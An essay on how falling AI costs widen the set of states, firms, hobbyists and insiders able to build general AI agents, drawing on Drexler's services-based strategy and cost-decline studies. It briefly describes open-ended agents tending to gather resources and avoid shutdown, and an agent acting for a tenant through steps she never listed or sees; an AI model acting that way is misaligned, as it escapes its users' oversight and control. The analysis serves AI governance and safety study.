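# How falling costs widen the set of people and organisations able to build general AI agents

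## What is a general AI agent, and why does it matter how many people can build one?

A general AI agent is a software system that plans and acts over many steps, across many kinds of task, towards a goal that somebody has given it or that it has formed along the way. An AI service performs one bounded task with bounded resources and then stops. One strategy for handling advanced AI, which grew out of the engineer Eric Drexler's work, is to get most of the benefits from many services, keep general agents rare, and use services to defend against the agents that appear anyway. Whether this strategy could work depends heavily on how many states, companies and individuals can build a general agent. That number may soon grow, because the cost of any given level of AI capability falls every year.

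### The parts of an AI system

Services and agents both run on a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine what it does. In training, a computer feeds the model enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the outputs slightly better. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, called FLOP. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it.

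Running a trained model is called inference. Companies that sell it usually charge per million tokens, which are pieces of words. Each use costs a small amount, whereas training is a large one-time cost.

The models relevant here are general-purpose, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. The report finds that recent gains come increasingly from what developers do after the initial training run. This includes post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks and teaches it to refuse harmful requests, and using more computing power at inference, so that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Neither requires repeating the initial run, so someone who obtains the weights can improve on the released model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small amount of new data)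 or paying for longer inference.

A model by itself only returns outputs. To make it act, a programmer wraps it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools and a memory and runs it in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal, finds the action named in its reply, carries it out (for example, by searching the web or sending an email), adds the result to the record, and calls the model again.

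Suppose a tenant in Lisbon who can't read Portuguese gets a letter from her landlord about her deposit. She pastes it into a translation service, where a model translates it into English and the job ends. The only change is that she can now read the letter.

Now suppose that she hands the letter to an agent and asks it to get the deposit back. The agent first produces a plan. It then translates the letter, looks up the tenancy rules, drafts a reply in Portuguese, sends it from her account and checks the inbox every morning. If the landlord refuses, it files a complaint. It might run for weeks with her passwords and perhaps her bank card, writing to people who don't know they are corresponding with software. She didn't list these steps, and she may not learn of all of them. Yet the model inside the agent could be the same one that did the translation, with its weights unchanged.

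Such an agent would not necessarily work well. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably finish coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They also found that leading systems had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows, which is where an agent handling a dispute over a deposit would go wrong. Both findings describe systems at that time and may soon be out of date.

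### Drexler's alternative to the single machine mind

The boundary between the tenant's two systems is less clear than the example suggests. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described services as doing something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". He was inclined to call a system an agent if it was best thought of as directed toward goals, planning, and interacting with the world, though he admitted that nobody has a sharp definition. By that test, a self-driving car is an agent, but a bounded one, because its task ends when it gets its passenger to an address. A translation system is not an agent, even if it has an expert's grasp of chemistry, history and human motives, because it only maps one string of characters to another. The services-based strategy is meant to avoid the trouble posed by systems at the far end of the range, which have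 open-ended goals and can turn to almost any task to pursue them.

Drexler gave his full account a year later in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report he wrote at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Studies of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had mostly pictured one mind-like machine that pursues a goal in the world and improves itself to pursue it better. Drexler started instead from what companies were already selling, such as translation, image recognition and internet search, and asked where further progress of the same kind would lead.

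Drexler's argument begins with AI research and development, which is a collection of tasks such as designing networks, choosing settings and running tests. If AI can eventually automate human tasks in general, it can automate these too, a few at a time, and each advance speeds up the next. So AI could improve very fast without any machine that rewrites itself. Continued far enough, this process yields services for practically every task, including developing new services. Drexler named this prospect comprehensive AI services, and in the talk he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". In this scheme, agents are "a class of service-providing products" that the system can make on request but does not need in order to advance.

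The safety argument depends on each service having a bounded task. An agent with unlimited goals for the indefinite future has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with nearly any such goal. A translation service has no such reasons, and if developers tune it for quality and economy, any computation it spends on something other than the text it is translating is waste. Drexler also argued that people would have little practical reason to build open-ended, self-modifying agents, because a full set of services could already do whatever such an agent could do for them.

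At the 2018 talk, an audience member pressed Drexler on whether a system that learns generally and is competent at everything would be more useful than a collection of separate services. Drexler replied that he could see no coherent way to train one, and asked what single objective would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the motion of tennis-playing robots. That was a fair question in 2018, but large language models have since weakened it considerably, because training on little more than text prediction produced models that translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

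Drexler has conceded a good part of this. After language models arrived, he judged that they had significantly weakened, though not defeated, his report's case that a single general system would be needlessly complex to build. General agents now looked more directly accessible than he had thought, and he expected people to develop them even though services had reduced their value. He thought a language model could emerge from training without goals of its own and still act as an agent with goals if someone prompted it to. Under his restated services model, we should expect a world where dangerous agents of superhuman ability are fairly easy to create and may be impossible to prevent altogether. He expected most of the danger to come from people who are careless, power-hungry or malicious.

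Drexler keeps the central idea in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and points out that working AI increasingly consists of many components, each with a bounded job in a structured workflow. He accepts that unified agents "may be developed", and that systems persistently pursuing unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and preserving themselves. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first reach people as many interacting services.

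Drexler's forecast seems right as a description of how most people meet AI. But for anyone who wants general agents to stay rare, the change he conceded matters more. In 2019 general agents were hypothetical, and the usual view was that building one would take a conceptual breakthrough. With language models, a service and an agent can share the same weights and differ only in their scaffold and instructions. If good AI services are common, the main ingredient of agents is therefore common too.

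### Why the number of builders matters

Drexler wrote in 2019 that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He expected advanced services to lower the barriers to making agents, and thought somebody would probably make them "unless actively prevented". The risks he listed for his own model included people building dangerous agents and bad actors becoming more powerful.

That leaves a services-based strategy to stop people from putting general agents into operation, contain the agents that get through, or do both. Stopping people requires knowing who could build an agent and having some leverage over each of them. A government could identify and negotiate with five such parties, but if there were fifty thousand, it would not know most of them. For containment, Drexler looked to defensive services with far greater resources than any attacker. Containment tolerates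 some failures, but the defender still has to know roughly how many hostile agents might act at once and how much computing power they might have. Both approaches therefore require an estimate of the number of builders, meaning states, firms, groups, individuals or insiders able to put a working general agent into operation.

Drexler's report leaves open whether AI capabilities will spread widely or become concentrated. He expected the capacity for AI research to be widespread, but he also thought that accelerating progress could open wide gaps between competitors and concentrate the strongest capabilities in a single leader if it relied on proprietary tools. He was more definite about hardware, writing that there was already "substantial reason to think" that affordable, widely available machines could run superintelligent-level AI faster than people work, given the right software. Training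 might be expensive, but its cost could be shared among every system that later used the result.

That sharing is possible because a machine's skills, unlike a person's, can be reproduced "at the cost of a software download". Every child has to learn arithmetic from the beginning, and Drexler reckoned that elementary mathematics alone takes up millions of person-years of learning every year. With machines, one party can pay for the training and another can run the agent, without the two even knowing each other.

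### Four ways to get the model, and four kinds of builder

A builder can get the model for an agent in four ways: train it, download it, rent it or steal it. These differ in what the builder ends up with and whether anyone can later take the model away.

| Route | What the builder holds | Who can still withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model | The weights, and the ability to make more | Nobody, short of seizing the machines |
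| Download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy | A full copy of the weights | Nobody; the publisher cannot recall copies |
| Rent a closed model, available only through its owner's service | No weights, only outputs at a price per token | The owner, by closing the account |
| Steal a closed model's weights | A full copy of the weights | Nobody, unless someone finds the copy |

Builders can combine these routes. In distillation, for example, a builder trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, which may be rented. Every builder still needs a scaffold, and everyone except the renter also needs computers to run the model.

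The builders include states, firms and hobbyists, which differ in their means and in who has power over them. States can pay for training and can protect a project by law or by secrecy. Firms range from the few that train the most capable models to the many that write a scaffold around somebody else's, but all of them have owners, bank accounts and an address. Hobbyists are private individuals and small groups who use their own money for any purpose, including fraud. They typically download a model or use a rented account.

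Insiders are people who work in a state or firm that already has a capable model. An engineer with permission to run an unreleased model doesn't need a training budget, and may not need to copy the weights out of the building, because she already has access to them and to the computers that run them. Insiders also make it harder to count builders. A company with two hundred such engineers is one builder for the purpose of regulation, but up to 201 if we count the company and each engineer who could start an agent without anyone's approval.

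### Three different counts

People often confuse three quantities when they discuss how common agents are or will be: the parties able to build a general agent, the parties that do build one, and the agents running at a given moment. In an invented country, ten thousand people and organisations have the skill, the hardware and a suitable model. Forty of them build an agent. Thirty-nine run one copy each, and the fortieth, a company, runs twenty thousand. The country then has 10,000 parties able to build an agent, 40 that have built one, and 20,039 running agents. Shutting down the company would remove nearly all the running agents but leave 9,999 parties still able to build one. The number of running agents can far exceed the number of builders because, as Drexler noted in 2019, a given AI architecture can be trained and run an indefinite number of times.

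Cheaper capability first increases the number of people and organisations able to build a general agent, and cheaper inference also lets each builder run more copies. How many do build one depends on what they want and what they fear. Drexler's argument that open-ended agents offer little practical value is about the typical incentives to build one, and it may well hold for most firms. It is much less reassuring when many are able to build an agent, because someone will then have even a very unusual motive. Drexler himself expected scientific curiosity and the old dream of a humanlike machine to keep some people trying.

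All three numbers differ from the number of people who use AI. Bengio and colleagues put that at 700 million or more a week for the leading systems. If the tenant in Lisbon buys a ready-made agent to try to recover her deposit, the number of running agents rises by one, but the builder is the company that sold it to her. If she rents a model and writes the scaffold herself, she is a builder too.

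## How fast is the cost of a given capability falling?

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI capability falls for three reasons. Chips get cheaper, so a dollar buys more computation. Training methods and data improve, so producing a model of a given ability takes less computation. Inference gets cheaper because developers get the same answers from smaller models, run them more efficiently and undercut one another's prices. Cheaper chips lower the cost of both training and inference, so estimates of the total savings must avoid counting them twice.

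Chips improve more slowly than training methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that better hardware raises FLOP per dollar by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while better training methods raise performance per FLOP by a factor of about 3. These gains multiply, so the dollar cost of training a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of about 3.9 a year.

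If a capability costs C₀ today and the cost falls by the same factor g every year, then after t years it costs

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of g each year, one that costs $100 million today will cost $100,000 after log(1,000)/log(g) years. That is about 6.3 years at g = 3, 3.9 years at g = 6 and 2.5 years at g = 16. Serious researchers have published all three values of g as estimates of progress in training. These estimates count FLOP, so converting them to dollars means multiplying each by the 1.3 for hardware, which shortens the times to roughly 5.1, 3.4 and 2.3 years.

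The formula treats g as constant for simplicity, but the evidence below suggests that g varies with the level of capability, the size of the training run and the year.

### Estimates of progress in training

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less arithmetic by 2019. That is a reduction by a factor of about 1.7 each year. Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

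In 2024, a team led by Anson Ho did the equivalent for language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Using data from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is the source of the threefold figure. The estimate covers pre-training, the large initial run, but not post-training.

AI benchmarks (standard tests) become too easy within a year or two, so an old model and a new one may have no informative benchmark in common. To make them comparable, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, onto a single scale. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and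 GPT-5 has 2.65.

The other obstacle was that bigger training runs usually come with newer methods, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused an improvement. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues assumed that

C = k · ln F + b

where C is now a model's capability, F is its training FLOP, k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k they needed models of different sizes made with the same recipe. They had three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, a year of better methods was worth as much as six times the compute.

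The estimate of 6 is fragile because k is based on only twelve models. The estimate is 5 using only the first LLaMA family, 4 using only the second, and 20 using only LLaMA 3.1. Extra compute seems to have improved the LLaMA 3.1 models less, so the equation attributes more of the overall progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, and they report a range from 1 to 50. Their central estimate rose to 9 when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

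Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind these estimates could change some of them by close to a factor of ten. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and several of its staff co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper. The essay also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. That would affect who benefits, because a carefully prepared dataset, unlike a published method, may not be free to copy.

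### Getting there first and catching up

The estimates so far mostly concern progress at the frontier, meaning how much better methods improve the best models that can be built on a given budget. Catching up is measured by how quickly, after somebody first reaches a capability, others can reach it with less compute.

Catching up should usually be faster than advancing the frontier. A follower knows that the capability is achievable and often has some idea how to achieve it. The follower can also use distillation, whereas the leader had no equally capable model to learn from. But at the frontier, even a very large increase in compute may add little capability, so better methods could matter a great deal there even if the measured rate looks modest.

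Catch-up is also easier to measure, since researchers need only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To measure frontier progress, they must estimate a counterfactual, such as what a laboratory would have achieved with today's budget and the methods of 2012. They approximate this by training small models with old methods and extrapolating from the results.

The highest of the three values of g in the example is a catch-up figure from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks, the method uses the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than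 any before. A line drawn through these models gives the yearly decline in training compute. Across a dozen scores, the median decline was a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's trust in each line was nearly 60.

The individual lines vary widely. The compute needed to reach a score of 50 fell about twofold a year, while the compute needed to reach 45 fell almost 30,000-fold a year. The line at 45 begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in the same range with far less, and training methods almost certainly did not improve tenfold in that week.

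Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that such brute-force models were largely responsible for the result. The MIRI author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and LLaMA 3.1-405B, and the weighted average dropped from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew that claim but still thought the method overstated catch-up. Newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests or seen the questions in training. Many also write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which moves some of the cost from training to use.

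The author and Shah ended up with similar predictions of how much compute the cheapest model at one particular score would need a year later. The author predicted a twentieth of the current amount, and Shah about a thirteenth. Both agreed that a 3-fold yearly reduction is too low an estimate for catching up. Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method in an appendix, where they got a median of about 10-fold and called the approach quite unreliable. The author's overall estimate is about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 200. For a builder who is following somebody else, an estimate of 10-fold to 20-fold a year seems reasonable, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

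### Methods that work only at large scale

A yearly average also hides differences between large and small training runs. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes how his team at the University of Chicago's XLab tested three well-known improvements on a language model with 165 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. One keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, one encodes the order of words, and one cuts traffic to the chip's memory. Together they helped as much as training with about 3.5 times the compute.

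The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, brought a far larger gain, which Josephson puts at 10 to 50 times, but only at large scale. Some other methods do nothing for a small model. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, saves memory, and its value became apparent only when models grew large enough for memory to run short. Josephson roughly estimates that methods like these, whose benefits depend on scale, account for about 99% of the historical gain. The gains from individual methods are one-off, so they can't be compared directly with the yearly rates above.

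The compute a hobbyist needs to train a small model may fall much more slowly than the published rate, g. Ho and colleagues' equation can't show this because it assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every size. They acknowledge that the decline might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, and that they lacked the data to check.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up AI research, objects that researchers can often predict from small experiments what will work in large ones. He points out that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which is still beyond most independent researchers. Josephson's evidence is also limited, because his team tested one small model and measured how well it predicted text,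 not what it could do.

Firms with thousands of chips can use such methods to reduce the computing they need in ways that a person with two chips can't, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained this very large model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while LLaMA 3.1-405B took roughly 31 million hours on more powerful chips. According to Josephson, the methods that helped DeepSeek-V3 most work best at scale.

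### The price of a token and the price of a task

Most builders will never train a large model, so the relevant cost for them is the cost of using one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell by a factor of more than ten between April 2023 and March 2025. In the underlying analysis, the price fell by factors of 9, 40 and 900 per year for three different levels of capability.

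But the cost of finished work also depends on how many tokens a model uses, and newer models often use many more. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, appeared about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and beat it on tests. It still cost more to use, because its price per token was similar and its answers were much longer.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the price of running a whole benchmark fell, using token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by their price at the time, and follows the models that offered the best score for the money. At a fixed score, the price of answering a set of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of about 5 a year, and the price of a set of competition mathematics problems by about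 12. For repairing real software, the task closest to what an agent does, the central estimate was also about 5, but it rests on so few models that the data are consistent with no decline.

They then tried to separate the causes of the price decline. Anyone with suitable machines can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Prices for open-weight models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. After they divided out the effect of cheaper hardware, using a 2024 estimate, a factor of about 3 a year remained for better algorithms. They attribute the faster fall in closed-model prices partly to shrinking profit margins.

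*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 3 a year with Epoch's eight-month halving time and a guess of about a factor of 4 a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and remarks on how closely they agree. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, since Epoch's figure is for training a model and Gundlach and colleagues' is for using it.

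*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a more recent study, finds a much slower decline. It combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores to estimate the monthly price of a token from a model of constant quality. That price fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. This puts g in the formula at about 1.7, and at that rate a thousandfold decline would take more than thirteen years.

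Almost all of this decline came from new models that offered more for about the same money. The prices of existing models fell by only 7% a year. The decline therefore came in steps. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data, and the index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. The result depends on which benchmarks go into the capability scale. Removing six benchmarks that models may have seen in training barely changes the ranking of models, but under one treatment of the data it cuts the yearly decline from 59% to 32%.

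Zhu's estimate differs from that of Gundlach and colleagues partly because they measured different things. Zhu's index averages over all models on sale, including those that are poor value, whereas a sensible builder looks for the cheapest model that will do the job. Yet even the prices of the cheapest models above a fixed level of quality fell by only 37% to 57% a year in Zhu's data, depending on the level. The later period probably explains some of the remaining gap. The choice of quality level may also explain some of it, because Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of science scores and only 1.7 for the lowest.

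Zhu could not establish whether the cost of finished tasks had risen or fallen. This is weak evidence against a decline, because the token counts all come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach that level across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so they can't refute that estimate.

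### Why an agent's bill can rise anyway

An agent's token bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it uses. If the price halves and the agent uses five times as many tokens, its owner pays two and a half times as much.

The number of tokens the model processes can grow very quickly because the scaffold resends the whole record at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model processes about 5 million tokens over 100 steps and about 20 million over 200, so doubling the steps quadruples the total. Sellers reduce the cost by heavily discounting text that the model has already processed. *Can your AI agent be cheaper? (2026)* breaks down the cost of a coding agent running on the model Kimi K3 at its low reasoning setting. This repeated text made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the bill. The agent's own output made up less than 4% of the tokens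 but more than half of the bill.

People also give better models harder tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* observes that harder tasks often need more steps, however good the model is. People who always want the best available model also pay for its longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell.

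The bills for running agents have grown because the agents are doing larger jobs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of running frontier models with the cost of human labour on tasks that the models complete half the time. The models cost about 3% as much, and that share had not risen as the tasks grew longer.

### Which figure applies to which builder

The frontier estimates apply to a state or company that wants to reach a new capability before anyone else, because it has nobody to copy. These estimates are a factor of 3 to 6 a year in FLOP and a little more in dollars. A state or company that wants to reproduce what a rival already has can expect a fall closer to the catch-up rate, a factor of 10 to 20 a year, provided that its training run is large enough to benefit from the methods that need scale. The rival can slow it down by restricting access to the stronger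 model, since some of the saving comes from training on that model's outputs.

For someone renting a closed model, the most relevant price is that of a finished task. The best-supported figure up to late 2025 is a fall of 5 to 10 times a year, and Zhu's results are a reason not to assume that this pace continued into 2026. The price per token is a good guide only for jobs whose length stays the same, such as translating a letter.

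A hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for its training. If she rents machines to run it, her cost for a given capability falls at the rate for open-weight models, a factor of 4.6 a year. If she runs it on a computer she already owns, then until she replaces it she benefits only from better models, which cut the cost by a factor of about 3 a year. None of these rates matters much to an insider, who doesn't have to buy the model or the machines.

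## Do falling costs create more builders, or only stronger leaders?

When training gets cheaper, a small company can afford to train a model that was out of its reach a year earlier. The largest companies get the same discount and can spend the savings on a better model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) concludes that when both groups benefit, capabilities spread to more people over time while the biggest spenders stay ahead.

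### How capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

In their model, money buys computation and computation buys performance. If a developer invests i dollars in a training run, its performance p is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into FLOP and depends on the chips, and f_a converts FLOP into performance and depends on the training methods. Both improve over time, and the combined improvement can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

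As costs fall, a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

Suppose a new capability would cost $10 billion to train today and the cost falls tenfold every year. A leading company that spends $1 billion on each training run can afford to train it after one year, a firm with $10 million after three, and a hobbyist with $10,000 after six. But by the time the firm can afford it, the leading company's $1 billion buys a model that would cost $1 trillion to train today.

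If budgets stay constant, the follower's delay is

delay = log(leader's budget / follower's budget) / log(g)

where g is the factor by which the cost falls each year. In the example, the delay is two years for the firm and five for the hobbyist, whichever capability we pick. The leader therefore keeps the same lead in years, while everything it could do five years ago is within the hobbyist's reach. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call this delay a critical period, because governments and companies can use it to test a new capability and prepare for its spread.

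### What the result assumes

Pilz and colleagues initially assume that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. They acknowledge that none of these assumptions is true, and relaxing each one can move the result in a different direction.

Leaders have greatly increased their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the leading company in the example triples its spending every year while the firm's budget stays flat, the firm's lag would grow by roughly half a year each year. The lag is two years now, but it would be more than four years for a capability that the leading company reaches five years from now.

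Leaders also keep some improvements to themselves. OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, which probably cost them less than an outsider would pay. If Josephson is right that many of the best methods help only in large training runs, small builders also gain less from published methods.

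By contrast, the assumption that people use only their own models overstates how long the hobbyist has to wait. The hobbyist doesn't have to wait five years if the leading company rents out its model or publishes the weights, or if someone steals them.

The leaders' advantage also depends on extra performance being valuable. Software could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times the budget can hardly do better today. As a task nears its maximum performance, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so smaller builders catch up. Leaders may still keep their customers, for instance by building the model into products that people already use.

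Finally, companies might spend less as efficiency improves. Many commentators predicted this in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 drew attention to how cheaply the company had trained its models. Epoch AI argued that spending would rise instead, because better methods make large training runs more rewarding and let customers afford more AI. Spending on AI compute had already risen more than a thousandfold while methods were improving quickly. The history of computers in general is less encouraging for the leaders. Chips kept improving, but computers' share of GDP grew only until about 2000 and then shrank, perhaps because most people already had the devices they wanted.

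AI shows little sign of such a plateau yet. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Who benefits also depends on the kind of improvement. Epoch AI expected the new design features of DeepSeek-V3 to work at larger scales, which would help the leaders as well as everyone else. It expected distillation mostly to widen access, since copying a stronger model does little for a company that already has the strongest one.

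### From cost to a number of builders

To turn a fall in cost into a number of new builders, we need to know how many people and organisations have each size of budget. Suppose that the number with a budget of at least C is

N(C) = k · C^(−a)

where k sets the overall number and a describes how quickly the number grows as the required budget shrinks. If a = 1, ten times as many actors can afford something at a tenth of the price. If a = 0.5, only about three times as many can.

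When the cost falls by a factor of g, the number of actors who can pay it grows by a factor of g^a. A sixfold fall therefore multiplies the number of potential builders by 6 if a = 1 and by about 2.4 if a = 0.5. If ten actors can afford a capability today and its cost falls sixfold every year, about 78,000 can afford it after five years with a = 1, compared with about 880 with a = 0.5.

These numbers are only an illustration. I chose both values of a for convenience, and a single curve is unlikely to describe governments, companies and teenagers alike. The relevant budget is what someone is willing to spend on an agent, which can be far less than they own.

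The same formula shows how the number of leaders could shrink while the number of builders grows. If the price of a frontier training run triples and budgets stay the same, the number who can pay for one falls to 33% of its previous level if a = 1 and to 58% if a = 0.5. In practice budgets also grow, so the number of leaders may fall more slowly or not at all.

### Counting the largest models

Training runs are easier to count than budgets. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will use more than 10^26 FLOP in training. Notable models include those that set records, attract many users or citations, or cost a lot to train.

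Epoch AI's projection has six inputs. It calculates the size of the largest training run in each year from investment in hardware, computing power per dollar, and the length of the run. It estimates how compute is distributed across the other models from the total number of notable models, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical spread of compute across models. Epoch AI then draws models at random from this distribution and counts those above the threshold.

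Epoch AI projects that, if past trends continue, there will be about 10 such models by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. It also gives a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off after companies finish the clusters they are already building, and an aggressive one, in which investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

| Scenario for 2030 | Cost of the largest training cluster | Notable models using over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Total notable models above 10^26 FLOP |
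|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

In the median scenario, hundreds of models exceed a fixed compute threshold, but only 11 are close to the size of the largest training run. A regulator that monitors every model above 10^26 FLOP would face a rapidly growing workload. If it raised the threshold each year to follow the largest run, it could keep the workload small, but it would stop monitoring models that it considered dangerous a few years earlier.

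We can't yet tell whether the projection is on track in 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, but it only runs to about mid-2025. The two with estimates above 10^26 FLOP are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate because their developers disclosed too little. By January 2026, the number of models above 10^26 could easily have reached either four or ten.

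The method did reasonably well on past data. When Epoch AI used data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024, the average error across four compute thresholds was 5 models. With data only up to 2019, it was 8.5. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* separately forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, roughly three to nine times the number on Epoch AI's list.

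The 33 models on the list, however, came from only about a dozen developers, so the list exaggerates the number of organisations that can train at this scale. But it greatly understates the number that can build an agent, because it leaves out the many variants that other people make by training an existing model further, and small builders mostly work on such variants. Epoch AI even counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

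Even among new training runs, the projection misses many of the smaller ones. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP in training, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate.

Better training methods make the undercount larger. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025 will take only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 2030. The 235 models in the median scenario would then be a small share of the models with that capability.

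### Will modest budgets catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the leaders' extra money will eventually buy them very little. They compare a "meek" builder, who never spends more than $1,000 on training a model, with a leader who starts with the same budget but multiplies it by about 3.6 every year.

They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next token of a text. With C as the training compute in FLOP, they use

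L(C) = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above that floor, so each further increase removes less. Both builders benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. Together, these gains increase the meek builder's effective compute about 4-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader.

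With these values, the difference in loss grows to about 0.20 in a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By then the leader still uses far more compute, but both models' losses are close to the floor.

The predicted timing is a reason for caution. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that $1,000 was enough to train a state-of-the-art model in 2017, so the gap should have peaked around 2020. Since then, the largest models have learned to write software and operate as agents, and nobody can train a comparable model from scratch for $1,000. Either small differences in loss correspond to large differences in what models can do, or the gap peaks much later than the default values imply. Under an older estimate of how quickly loss falls with compute, the peak comes about ten years after the start instead of three.

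Their real-world evidence is also mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were quickly catching up with the best models at any price. But when they grouped models by size, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They called the data inconclusive. The pattern fits the idea that low-budget users can catch up by running good models well before low-budget developers can catch up by training them.

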